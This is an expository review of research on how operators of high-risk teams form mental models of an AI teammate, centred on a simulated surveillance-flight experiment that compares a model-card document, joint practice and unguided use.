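# How operators of high-risk teams come to understand an AI teammate: documentation, joint training and unguided use

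## What a mental model of an AI teammate is and how operators form one

An AI teammate is an artificial intelligence system that has its own role in a team and acts with some independence. People who work with one need a working idea of what it can do, where it fails and how it chooses its actions, which psychologists call a mental model. Familiarization is whatever an organisation does to build that model before or during the work.

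*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, simulates a surveillance flight in which a pilot flies one aircraft and an AI system flies another. Together they have to find out which sites on the ground are hostile and how far each site's weapons reach. Either aircraft can identify a hostile site from a safe distance, but measuring the reach of its weapons means flying within their range. When a new site appears on the display, the pilot has a few seconds to send the AI aircraft in, go in personally or leave the site alone. The right choice depends on things the display does not show: whether the AI aircraft can survive a hit that would destroy the pilot's, whether it will go in without an order or head for a nearer target, and whether it will keep going once it has taken damage.

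### Teams, teammates and tools

A high-risk team works in what Bowers and colleagues call a high-stakes domain, where poor performance can lead to injury, death or a significant loss of resources. Military tactical teams are the standard example. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas attribute the difficulty of these teams' work to specialised roles, incomplete or conflicting information, time pressure, and errors with severe consequences. Under those conditions, teammates have little chance to explain themselves.

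Researchers disagree about whether a machine can belong to a team. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US National Academies counted an AI system as a team member when its work and the humans' work depend on each other and it acts with a degree of autonomy. An infantry soldier's gun, helmet and map are not team members, because none has its own part in a shared task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word "teammate" raises hopes that designers cannot meet. He prefers terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals. The committee replied that military teams have long included animals and that membership does not imply equal authority, though it conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of a good teammate. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue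 and colleagues (2026) placed AI systems on a spectrum from simple instruments to dynamic partners, and they also deny that "teammate" implies human-like agency. Shneiderman's objection is in effect about mental models, since the label is among the first things an operator learns about the machine.

### What a mental model does

Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, compared how control engineers and cognitive psychologists used the term "mental model" and found that they agreed on its purposes, which are to describe, explain and predict a system. Prediction matters most to a pilot who has only seconds to act. A mental model covers why the system exists, how it operates, what it is doing now and what it looks like.

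Rouse and Morris also warned that if "mental model" means everything a person knows, research on it can only conclude that people have to know something to do their jobs. They admitted that their own definition did not fully remove the problem, and it persists. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a 2027 workshop, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues complain that researchers still use the term interchangeably with related ideas such as folk theories, and that they measure mental models with methods ranging from interviews and drawings to prediction tests, which makes results hard to compare.

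In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman distinguished a system itself from the account of it that designers or teachers draw up, the model of it that a user holds, and a researcher's model of the user's model. The user's model only has to work, so it may lack the accuracy, consistency and completeness that designers aim for in their account.

Norman watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on three types of calculator. They pressed the clear key several times before each problem on every machine, although only one type needed clearing. One user explained: "I always take extra steps. I never take short cuts." The habit added a keystroke or two, but users didn't have to remember which rules applied to which calculator. From observations like these, Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices,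 and that they have trouble "running" a model in their heads to predict what will happen next. An operator could easily bring the same kind of habit to an AI aircraft, for instance by steering it by hand to places it would have gone anyway, which would take attention the operator needs elsewhere. Norman's observations also mean that smooth operation is weak evidence of understanding, because a wrong model can work well until an unusual case comes up.

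Knowing what a system does is different from knowing how it works. One pilot may have noticed that the AI aircraft usually heads for the nearest site. Another may know that it counts only sites that match its current search settings, and that in automatic mode it changes those settings based on its damage and the number of hostile sites nearby. On a quiet day, both pilots will make the same prediction. When the aircraft has taken several hits, only the second has reason to expect a change. Knowing the mechanism helps an operator predict behavior in situations they have never seen, but this knowledge takes longer to acquire and is harder to apply in seconds.

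Stout and colleagues suggest a limit to how much a teammate needs to know. In a two-seat fighter, the pilot probably does not have to understand in detail how the flight officer's radar works, but does have to know when it cannot supply a crucial piece of information, so as to provide that information instead. For an AI teammate, the equivalent is knowing its error boundary, which separates the situations it handles correctly from those in which it fails.

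### Shared mental models

Team members have to predict each other as well as the task. In 1993 Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed that teams work best when members hold similar models of four things. A shared mental model is the overlap between members' individual models, and it lets them anticipate one another when there is no time to talk. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research that followed. The table applies the four models to the surveillance pair.

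| Model | What it covers | For the pilot and the AI aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them | Which sites remain, how much time is left, what a hit costs |
| Equipment | The technical systems and how they work | Sensors, display, command panel |
| Team interaction | Roles and patterns of communication | Who covers which area, which orders the AI aircraft accepts, when it acts without one |
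| Team | Teammates' strengths, weaknesses and tendencies | How much damage the AI aircraft can take, how it picks its next site |

An AI teammate fits this scheme awkwardly because it is both equipment and a teammate. An operator who has learned its controls and sensor ranges understands it as equipment but may still know nothing about how it tends to behave. Narayanan and Feigh (2025) point out in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* that knowledge of teammates depends on the particular members involved, whereas models of the task stay relatively stable.

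The evidence for the theory comes mostly from human teams. Stout and colleagues describe a 1952 study in which members of B-29 bomber crews took a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven other crew members. Crews that knew more about each other's jobs also received better ratings. This is a correlation, and good crews may simply learn more about each other. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, measured mental models before performance in 71 newly formed combat teams of conscripts in the Singapore Armed Forces. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier rated how closely each pair of 14 statements about tasks and equipment was related, and did the same for 14 statements about teamwork. Three experienced captains supplied the expert answers. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six military tasks. Teams whose members held similar models did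 better, and so did teams whose models were closer to the captains'.

Similarity and accuracy are separate properties of mental models, since a whole team can agree and be wrong. Some laboratory studies have found that accuracy helps, and others have found no significant effect.

It is uncertain how far findings about shared mental models in human teams apply to teams with an AI. When Andrews and colleagues reviewed the field, no one had yet shown a quantitative link between a shared human-AI model and better team performance. They define the shared part of two teammates' models as whatever leads both to equivalent expectations. Human teammates often develop these expectations by arguing. One study in the review found that teams developed shared models when members openly disagreed and then settled the difference. There is little research on what would replace that process with an AI teammate.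 If designers have fixed the AI's behaviour in advance, the operator has to do most of the adjusting.

### How an operator's model forms

Researchers do not fully understand how these models develop, but the points they agree on suggest a sequence that begins before the operator meets the AI teammate.

Operators start with expectations drawn from other machines and from what they have heard about AI. In the Georgia Tech study, participants without a background in machine learning tended to assume that all such systems keep learning on the job. Those with that background often applied what they knew of similar programs to an agent that did not behave that way. Sanchez and colleagues give an example with more serious consequences. Someone who believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a programmer's list of files for version-control software to skip, may send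 sensitive data to an outside company. Norman's calculator users made the same kind of mistake when they mixed up the rules of similar devices. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues report in an overview of research on human-AI teams that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people overestimate the AI's abilities at the outset.

Operators' early guesses about a new human colleague are usually better than their early guesses about an AI teammate. Members of a human team share an inherent understanding of how people think and behave, as Bowers and colleagues argue, even when their jobs differ. A pilot can assume without being told that a new wingman does not want to be shot down, gets tired, and will probably speak up if an order makes no sense. None of this holds for an AI aircraft unless its designers made it so. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) uses "theory of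 mind" for models of other people and "theory of machine" for models of AI agents. In practice people mix the two, because they respond to technology socially, as Lee and See (2004) note in *Trust in automation*. An operator who sees an AI teammate handle a hard case may therefore assume that it can handle an easy one, which is a fair inference about a person but an unsafe one about a machine.

Operators next get information from a briefing, a manual or a colleague, but by then they already have some mental model of the AI. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022), in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, stress that an explanation helps only if it connects with that model, at a level of detail that makes sense to the person. For example, a pilot in a hurry may get nothing from a formula for the aircraft's risk threshold that an engineer might find informative.

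Then the operator watches the AI teammate at work and starts to predict what it will do. Norman describes people adjusting their models through use until they get a workable result. Operators learn this way from the situations that come up, so a pilot who has flown ten uneventful flights with an AI aircraft has seen only how it behaves on uneventful flights.

Sooner or later an operator's prediction fails. Suppose the aircraft has gone in to every hostile site so far and the pilot expects it to go in to the next one, but it flies past. The pilot now knows that something in the mental model is wrong, but not what. The aircraft may have taken more damage than its rules allow for going in, it may have failed to detect the site, or its radio link may have dropped the order. Each explanation calls for a different correction to the model, and the pilot cannot tell from the event alone which is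 right.

How operators revise their mental models is the least certain part of the process. Andrews and colleagues report two views. In one, models change gradually, though possibly faster in less experienced operators. In the other, they change in spurts, and only when a new model is available to replace the old one. If the second view is right, a surprised operator without a better explanation will keep the old model and treat the surprise as a fluke. Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's beliefs, also favors keeping the old model, and *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) cites evidence that it helps sustain wrong models. Operators may also add a superstition to the model, such as always giving the order twice, which can work for a long time without helping them find the cause of the surprise.

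### Trust, situation awareness and explanations

Trust is easily confused with understanding. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, trust guides people's reliance on automation when a complete understanding is impractical. A complete understanding of a complex AI teammate usually is impractical. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is in the situation at hand, rather than exceeding that reliability (overtrust) or falling short of it (undertrust). A good mental model should help operators calibrate their trust, but an operator who can predict an AI teammate very well may refuse to rely on it for that very reason.

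Narayanan and Feigh had participants place food and generators in a storm-struck city with the help of two AI agents, each of which was right half the time. They told some participants beforehand that the agents could process the same information inconsistently, and explained how this affected the maps on the screen. Participants who were not told this were more vigilant, but those who were told judged the agents' relative competence more accurately when the two conflicted. Caution can therefore come from not understanding a system, so a supervisor should not assume that a careful operator knows where the dangers are.

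Situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. According to Andrews and colleagues, a mental model stays in long-term memory whatever the person is doing, while situation awareness arises when the person applies that model to what they see. Either can fail without the other. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades. Stout and colleagues describe this as a failure to notice a change, and it is not obvious that better knowledge of how autopilots work would have helped.

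An explanation of a single decision is also different from a mental model. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for one output, from global ones, which describe the system's behaviour as a whole. A local explanation can help an operator build a mental model, but a pilot who knows why the aircraft turned left a minute ago does not yet know when it will turn left again.

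Their own experiment instead gave people more context about the task. Ninety people recruited online played a mission commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars, while an AI adviser made the same judgment in parallel. Before seeing the AI's initial verdict, participants who had no information about conditions at Mars agreed with it about 60 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 80 to 95 percent for those who saw satellite positions, dust storms and the entry angle. Once participants saw the verdict, agreement rose to about 90 percent in every group, so those with less context were changing their minds to match the AI. The researchers interpreted this as over-reliance. But the AI was always right, so the result cannot show whether better-informed participants would have caught a mistake.

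### Three routes to a mental model

Operators can form a mental model of an AI teammate through documentation, joint training or unguided use. Documentation is written information that operators study, such as a model card (a short standard description of a machine-learning system) adapted for them. Joint training is planned practice of the task with the AI teammate. Unguided use is working or experimenting with the teammate without instruction about it.

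Documentation, joint training and unguided use differ most in how they teach operators about rare failures. A document can describe a failure the operator has never seen, and joint training can stage it. In unguided use, the operator learns about it only when it happens, possibly at a bad moment. But a document leaves operators to work out how the AI will behave from a written description, while direct experience gives them immediate practice at predicting it.

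Older evidence suggests that how people learn a system shapes their mental model of it. Rouse and Morris describe a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens in which some people learned a system by controlling it manually and others by monitoring its automatic control. When both groups then monitored the automatic system, those with manual training did better, even though they could no longer feel the control stick. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had formed different mental models. That inference is indirect, and the system was far simpler than an AI teammate. Bowers and colleagues studied the question in a human-AI team, giving one group of participants a document about the AI aircraft, another a practice round alongside it, and a third neither.

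## An experiment comparing three ways to introduce an AI teammate

All three groups, 60 participants in total, averaged nearly the same score, although Bowers and colleagues had predicted that people who got to know the AI aircraft beforehand would score higher. The groups played differently, mostly in the first half of the experiment. People who had read about the AI aircraft or practised with it were quicker to send it into danger in their place.

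### The game

Each participant steered one aircraft by clicking on a map on a computer screen, while a program flew the team's other aircraft. The team had four minutes to identify as many sites as possible as neutral or hostile and to identify the hostile sites' weapons. The game counted a weapon as identified when the team had measured its range. Only identifying weapons required an aircraft to risk damage. Each aircraft began with 10 health points.

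The researchers made the AI aircraft better at withstanding weapons than the participant's, partly because a real uncrewed aircraft would probably have a different design and partly to give participants a strength they could exploit. The scoring also made it better to risk the AI aircraft, because only the participant's aircraft earned points for health left at the end, and the penalty for losing it was 400 points, compared with 300 for the AI aircraft. The sensible strategy was therefore to send the AI aircraft in close while the participant identified sites from a distance.

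Participants could change at any moment how closely they controlled the AI aircraft, by choosing among three modes.

| Mode | Who decides what the AI aircraft looks for, and in which area | Who decides its route |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | The program | The program, which heads for the nearest site that fits the current settings |
| Priorities | The participant | The program, in the same way |
| Override | Nobody; the search stops | The participant, who sends the aircraft to a point or orders it to hold |

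Auto mode uses two formulas. The first determines whether the aircraft looks for weapons as well as sites, based on its remaining health and the number of hostile sites nearby. The second sends the aircraft to one quarter of the map only if that quarter has at least seven more unidentified sites than any other.

### The three introductions

Everyone heard the same briefing on the rules, their role, the AI aircraft and the commands it accepts. Each of the three groups had 20 people. The document group read six pages modelled on a model card, covering how the aircraft plans its path, its strengths and weaknesses, its decision rules, and technical details such as what information the program receives. The practice group read nothing but had the AI aircraft beside them in a training round that did not count. The control group got neither. The document and control groups flew the training round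 alone.

All 60 participants then played four scored rounds on the same four maps. The researchers paused each round three times to ask where both aircraft were and how much health each had left, a standard test of situation awareness. After the last round, they surveyed them on trust and workload, gave them a three-question quiz about the AI aircraft and interviewed them.

Members of the control group knew the commands from the start and had flown with the AI aircraft for 16 minutes by the time they took the quiz. The experiment therefore compares head starts that differ in size and kind.

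The practice round also mixed joint training with unguided use, since participants could watch the aircraft and try out commands without consequences. More direction might have changed the result. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues compared guided with self-paced practice on a logistics task and found that teamwork was much more robust when they showed people early on how to use the AI's help.

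### What participants found useful

In the interviews, 23 people said it helped to know how the AI aircraft makes its decisions, especially how it plans a path and picks the next site. Knowing this let them anticipate what it would do and give an order only when its plan differed from theirs. Sixteen of the 23 had not read the document and had worked this out by watching.

Thirteen people valued knowing the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses, above all that weapons were less of a threat to it. Nine of them were among the 20 people in the document group, and four were among the other 40. This is probably because a flight path is visible on the screen from the first minute, whereas participants can learn about toughness only by comparing the damage that each aircraft takes. The counts are biased, though, because the interviewers went through the document with the people who had read it, which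 reminded them of its contents, but asked everyone else what they had noticed for themselves.

Most participants judged the two Auto formulas too complex to use during play. The other technical details, such as the program's use of fixed rules, appealed mainly to people with a background in AI. Eight of the 20 people who read the document said they needed a round or two before they could act on it.

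### How the groups played

All three groups spent more than 70 percent of their time in Priorities mode, in which they set the goal and the program chose the route. Of the three groups, the document group used Override the most and Auto the least, while the practice group used Auto the most, particularly in the first two rounds.

Six people from the document and control groups said they did not understand Auto and were unwilling to experiment with it once points were at stake. The document described how Auto works, including its formulas, but that was apparently not enough to make people try it. In the practice group, eight people called Auto effective, compared with two in the other groups combined. Even so, the practice group gradually used Auto less in later rounds, perhaps because they had explored it and found something better. How tightly people controlled the aircraft had no significant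 effect on the score, so using Auto more was not in itself a sign of success.

The groups differed most clearly in who took the risks. Both prepared groups ordered the AI aircraft to look for weapons more often than the control group did, and restricted it to sites less often. Document readers tended to shift the most risk to it, identifying sites themselves and leaving the weapons entirely to the AI aircraft.

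The control group began to do the same in later rounds, and by rounds three and four the groups' strategies were similar. Preparation helped people make this discovery about eight minutes of play sooner, but many made it unaided. Eight minutes matter little in a game, but on a real surveillance flight, an operator who has not yet learned which aircraft can survive a hit could lose one in that time.

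Preparation made no visible difference to how teams divided the map. Most participants took one half and sent the AI aircraft to the other. The minority who kept the two aircraft together tended to score badly.

### What a hit costs

Whether sending in only the AI aircraft was wise depends on how the game awarded points.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| A site identified | +10 |
| A weapon identified | +5 |
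| Each health point the participant has left | +70 |
| Each second left on the clock when the team finishes | +15 |
| Participant's aircraft lost | −400 |
| AI aircraft lost | −300 |

A participant who stays out of weapon range can still earn about 1,300 points, with 600 for the team identifying every site and 700 for ending the round with full health. Weapons that the AI aircraft identifies add 5 points each.

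Going in personally adds almost nothing directly to the score, and losing one health point subtracts as much as fourteen weapons add. But a team collects the time bonus only if it has identified every site and every weapon, and the AI aircraft cannot identify all the weapons alone in four minutes, so a participant who wants the bonus has to take some of the risk.

Leaving aside the few points for weapons, a participant who loses *h* health points and finishes *s* seconds early scores 15*s* − 70*h* points more than one who plays safe. Finishing just under five seconds early makes up for each lost health point, so a participant who loses three breaks even at 14 seconds. The fastest team finished 84 seconds early and gained 1,260 points, more than the whole health bonus. A participant who loses the aircraft loses the 700-point health bonus and another 400 points as a penalty, so taking the risk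 can lower the score by 1,100 points.

Bowers and colleagues report that many participants lost more points to damage than they gained by finishing early, although the best players earned both bonuses.

| | Control | Document | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Standard deviation (spread) | 236 | 140 | 253 |

The averages differ by 20 points at most, the value of two sites or of finishing less than a second and a half sooner.

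### Did the document make people too cautious?

Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document led players to the best-known strategy fastest but made them stick to it, which kept many from scoring higher. Most of the players who left all the risk to the AI aircraft and finished near 1,300 were in the document group. That group also had the narrowest spread of scores, with few unusually high or low ones.

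It is hard to argue that the average player in the document group was too cautious, because no group's average reached the 1,300 points that safe play earned. Even the practice group, which experimented more and took more chances, averaged only 1,295. Members of the document group had less chance of an exceptional round but also had fewer terrible ones. A score one standard deviation above the average was 1,548 in the practice group and 1,427 in the document group, while a score one standard deviation below was 1,042 and 1,147, respectively.

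Which pattern is better depends on the purpose. Participants had a reason to gamble because the top fifth of scorers earned a 25 percent bonus on their pay, and a steady 1,300 may not have been enough to win it. An organisation that flies real missions usually cares more about avoiding disasters than about record times. The document group also had the highest average in the last round, after its readers had had time to use the information.

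The criticism is stronger for skilled players. A participant who could finish 30 seconds early while losing two health points would give up 310 points by playing safe. If the document discouraged such people from finding out how good they were, it lowered their scores. The group averages don't show how many such players there were, and the researchers did not have the same people try both strategies.

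These participants were cautious only with their own aircraft. They were more willing than the other participants to put the AI aircraft at risk. This was correct in this game, and the document had given them reason to do it. A document that overstated an AI teammate's toughness might have made them just as confident, with worse results.

### What participants understood

In the quiz, participants said what the AI aircraft would do in three situations. The table shows the percentage of each group that answered correctly.

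| Situation | Control | Document | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it choose a distant cluster of sites or a single site nearby? | 45.0 | 60.0 | 47.4 |
| Will it make detours to identify sites on the way to an area the participant has chosen? | 75.0 | 80.0 | 89.5 |
| Will it favour a quarter of the map with six more sites than the others? | 30.0 | 45.0 | 47.4 |
| Average number correct, out of 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

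The prepared groups scored about a third of a question higher than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The question about the nearby site offered two possible answers. If the other questions did too, a person guessing at random would average 1.5 correct answers, the same as the control group's score after four rounds with the aircraft.

The last question was a trick question, since the program needs a margin of seven sites and the question gave it six. Fewer than half of each group answered it correctly, even among the people who had read about the rule. Bowers and colleagues observe that the practice group understood path planning better than the document group. The difference was 17 of 19 people in the practice group against 16 of 20 in the document group (the 19 is inferred from the percentages). Three questions are too few to rank groups with such similar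 scores.

The interviews more clearly suggest that the groups understood the AI aircraft in different ways. When asked how it worked, eight people in the document group repeatedly explained its actions by its internal processes, compared with four people in the other groups. Fifteen people in the practice group described it by what it visibly did, as did 11 in the control group and eight in the document group. Four people in the control group treated it as a black box, compared with one in each of the other groups. The document readers may partly have been repeating the document's vocabulary, since they did not predict the aircraft's behaviour noticeably better than people who had practised with it.

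Experience with AI helped less than the researchers expected. In the two prepared groups, people with such experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz and people without it averaged 2.11. In the control group, people with experience did better, averaging 1.69 against 1.14, but those averages are consistent with only 13 experienced people and seven inexperienced ones, so two or three answers could have changed the result. Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced participants' preconceptions misled them. The novices' belief that any such system keeps learning could also mislead a pilot, who would expect the AI aircraft to stop repeating a mistake when this one would have repeated it every time.

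Earlier work in the same laboratory found similar misunderstandings. *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 27 people acted as analysts on a simulated surveillance aircraft flown by an automated pilot. Those without AI experience arrived with higher expectations and tended to be less satisfied. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, also by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, reports that two participants unfamiliar with AI read intentions into the pilot's movements, as if it were pursuing its own goals or making suggestions. Both papers describe the same simulated mission and may well draw on the same people, so together they count as one piece of supporting evidence.

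### Effort, frustration and micromanagement

The practice group reported significantly more effort and frustration than the other two groups, although Bowers and colleagues had expected an introduction to make the work easier. Its overall workload rating was also a little higher, but not significantly. The three groups did about equally well on the situation awareness questions.

The training round may not have caused the frustration. Across the experiment, frustration was higher among people who identified more weapons than the AI aircraft did, whose team took more damage or who finished early. All three were associated with riskier play, which was more common in the practice group than among document readers. A supervisor who hears complaints from operators after practice should find out whether the frustration came from the practice or from how they chose to fly afterwards.

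Individual habits varied more than the group averages indicate. Some participants gave the AI aircraft no orders in four rounds. Seven others steered it almost continuously from point to point and neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round.

Bowers and colleagues do not report which groups those seven people belonged to. The document group used Override significantly more than the others, but a few compulsive steerers in a group of 20 could account for much of the difference, in which case the document would have had little effect on Override use.

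Agbeyibor and colleagues similarly describe a few participants in the automated-pilot study who kept overriding the pilot's search pattern because they wanted to choose it themselves. This behavior may reflect a personal tendency, and Bowers and colleagues ask whether that tendency is common among people who choose high-risk careers. If it is, a document will probably not remove it, because the seven already knew that the AI aircraft could find its own way.

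### How firm the results are

Bowers and colleagues called a difference significant when its *p* value was below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in twenty. They published 15 such values.

| Difference | *p* |
|---|---|
| Prepared groups less often told the AI aircraft to look only for sites | 0.0007 |
| Practice group used Auto more in rounds one and two | 0.014 |
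| Practice group reported more effort | 0.016 |
| Groups differed in handing over weapons in rounds one and two | 0.0199 |
| Prepared groups more often told the AI aircraft to look for weapons | 0.021 |
| Document group used Auto less | 0.025 |
| Practice group reported more frustration | 0.027 |
| Document group used Override more | 0.031 |
| Practice group changed modes in later rounds, away from Auto | 0.05 |
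| Control group members with AI experience did better on the quiz | 0.11 |
| In the document group, the AI aircraft identified a larger share of the weapons | 0.115 |
| Practice group had a higher overall workload | 0.12 |
| Document group's scores had a narrower spread | 0.184 |
| People with AI experience less often had the AI aircraft look for weapons (25 against 35 percent of the time) | 0.192 |
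| Groups differed on the quiz | 0.37 |

Eight of the 15 p-values fall below the threshold. If preparation had no effect, fewer than one would do so by chance on average, so preparation almost certainly changed how people played. It is less certain which of the eight differences are real. A strict correction for the number of tests would lower the threshold to about 0.003, and only the result at the top of the table would pass. That result fits the conclusion that preparation makes people readier to use the AI aircraft for weapons.

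The table also shows that the document group's scores may have a narrow spread because of who happened to be in the group. The criticism of excessive caution rests partly on that narrow spread.

Small groups also make null results weak evidence, so Bowers and colleagues go too far when they write that theirs refute their predictions about scores and workload. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, warns that the absence of a significant effect is not evidence of no effect. He estimates that a three-group experiment needs about 145 people in each group to detect an effect of typical size in psychology. With 20 in each, a test across the groups detects a medium-sized difference about 40% of the time and a large one about 80% of the time.

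If the spreads in scores reflect differences between people, the 20-point gap between the practice and control groups has a margin of error of roughly 155 points either way. Practice could have raised scores by the equivalent of two health points per round, or lowered them by nearly as much, without the experiment detecting it. The study found no benefit to scores, but a modest one remains possible.

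### Who took part and what they flew with

The participants were university students and staff aged 18 to 39, all of whom were required to have played video games for at least an hour a week at some point. Fifty-five of the 60 had played for more than five hours a week. Gamers are used to learning a system by trying things, which probably helped both the practice group and the control group, whose members had to learn everything during the scored rounds. Professional operators who are less at ease with games might gain more from the document. They might also be more careful with a teammate when a mistake has consequences beyond a lower score.

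The AI aircraft was unusually easy to describe because programmers had written its rules by hand, so the document's writers could explain exactly how it chose its next site. A system that has learned its behaviour from data has no such rules to copy, and its choices may also be harder to work out by watching. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 62 students herded virtual cattle with one of three AI partners, which all moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose which animal to go after.

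One partner followed a rule drawn from human play, and pairs with that partner herded most like two humans. Pairs whose partner had learned by playing against copies of itself differed most from human pairs, and pairs whose partner had learned alongside the rule-based one fell in between. The study measured coordination, not understanding, and its rule imitated people, which the aircraft's rule was not meant to do. It still suggests that the Georgia Tech results describe a favourable case, and that an operator with a learned teammate may need more preparation than a document or four minutes of practice.

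The experiment also covered only one kind of team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types and questions whether findings carry over from one type to another. In the Georgia Tech game, either aircraft could do the whole job, the human gave the orders, and the pair worked together for less than half an hour. The lesson about sending in the tougher partner depends on the two being interchangeable. A medical team in which the AI reads scans and the surgeon operates cannot make that choice, although its members would still want to know when the AI is likely to be wrong.

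The experiment offers the least evidence on that last point because, although the AI aircraft had weaknesses, the researchers planned no hidden failures. In the automated-pilot study, the pilot avoided enemy weapons by calculating a safe path. In a few crowded situations, the calculation found no solution, and the pilot flew into weapon range without warning. Participants who did not take over in time suffered damage, and Agbeyibor and colleagues interpret their failure to step in as over-reliance. Bowers and colleagues did not test whether reading six pages or doing a practice round would prepare people to take over in such situations, which may be the most important test for a high-risk team.

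### The recommendation to combine methods

Bowers and colleagues recommend introducing an AI teammate through documentation, structured training with it and a period of free exploration, because the methods make up for each other's gaps. Participants who read the documentation learned early that the AI aircraft could take the risks, but they needed time to apply the information and tended to avoid the mode they had not tried. Participants who had practised tried that mode readily but were less able to explain the aircraft's inner workings.

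The experiment did not test a document combined with structured practice. No group received both a document and practice, and participants in the training round were free to try what they liked. The two could reinforce each other, or reading the document first could narrow what people try in practice, as it may have narrowed their play in the scored rounds. The order of reading and practising may also affect the results.

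A proper test would compare a group that gets all three parts with groups that spend the same total time on reading alone or practice alone. If the times differed, a combined programme could do better simply because it lasts longer. The test would also need enough people to detect a modest gain, and some moments when the AI teammate fails. Until someone runs that test, an organisation can adopt the recommendation as a sensible precaution but cannot cite a measured benefit.

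## What operators need to know about an AI teammate

Operators have little time and will forget much of what they hear, so however an organisation introduces an AI teammate, a fact about it is worth teaching if knowing it could change what they do. For example, an operator who knows that an aircraft's camera loses vehicles under trees will find another way to search the woods, but knowing the size of its neural network would not change what the operator does.

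### Four kinds of knowledge

Operators need to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses relative to their own. An operator told that a robot finds 85 percent of buried mines can't act on that figure without knowing how many a person finds. People make this comparison badly without guidance. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, participants tended to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Asiala and McCarthy (2025), in *Team Training in the Age of AI*, say the usual mismatch is that AI has great computing power but lacks common sense. An AI that sorts thousands of radio messages a minute may mistake a joke for a threat, so the operator should read the alarming ones personally.

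Operators also need to know when the AI fails and what a failure looks like. For example, a search robot may miss objects in a smoky room and report the room as empty, with nothing in the report to show that its view was poor. An operator who knows this will send someone to check the smoky rooms.

An operator who knows how the AI sets priorities can predict its next move, and participants in the Georgia Tech experiment mentioned this knowledge as useful more often than anything else. For example, if a supply drone always serves the nearest unit first, its operator can leave it alone most of the day but has to step in when a distant unit is about to run out of ammunition.

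Finally, operators need to know which commands change the AI's behaviour and what side effects those commands have. In the game that Bowers and colleagues built, an AI aircraft ordered to hold position would not go back to searching by itself, even if the participant meant the pause to be brief.

### What operators expect beforehand

Familiarization has to correct operators' expectations as well as give them facts. Zhang, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *An Ideal Human*, surveyed 213 people about AI teammates in multiplayer online games and interviewed 20 of them. Respondents had mixed feelings about AI teammates but were positive about working with them in future. They wanted an AI teammate to be skilled at the game, share their understanding of it, communicate, and behave and perform like a human. Their willingness to work with one depended partly on their existing attitudes to AI and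 their experience of working with people.

Asiala and McCarthy, of the training company Sonalysts, interpret these findings as an expectation of flawless performance and seamless communication, and conclude that training should teach the AI's limits. The wish for a human-like teammate may do more harm than the wish for a flawless one, because a single mistake disproves the belief that a machine never errs, while operators can go on believing that it errs as a person would after many mistakes. That belief makes them relax on easy cases. Soldiers and surgeons may also have lower or simply different expectations than players of online games.

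### The error boundary

The idea of an error boundary comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which studies a simple kind of teamwork in which an AI recommends an answer and a person accepts or overrides it. *Beyond Accuracy* treats the boundary as a function that labels every possible case by whether the AI's answer is right or wrong. It treats the person's mental model as a second function that labels the same cases by whether the person trusts the AI with them. Where the two functions disagree, the person either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

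An operator and an AI teammate may not use the same information. A doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which is not in the electronic record, while the AI may have test results that the doctor has not seen. An error that follows a strict rule in the AI's data can therefore look random to the doctor.

To find out which boundaries people can learn, Bansal and colleagues had online workers run an imaginary assembly line. An AI named Marvin recommended whether each object was defective. A worker who accepted correct advice earned 4 cents, and one who accepted wrong advice lost 16. Pressing a "compute" button instead always gave the right answer but earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right. The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so workers could not learn to recognise defects and could make money only by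 learning when Marvin was wrong.

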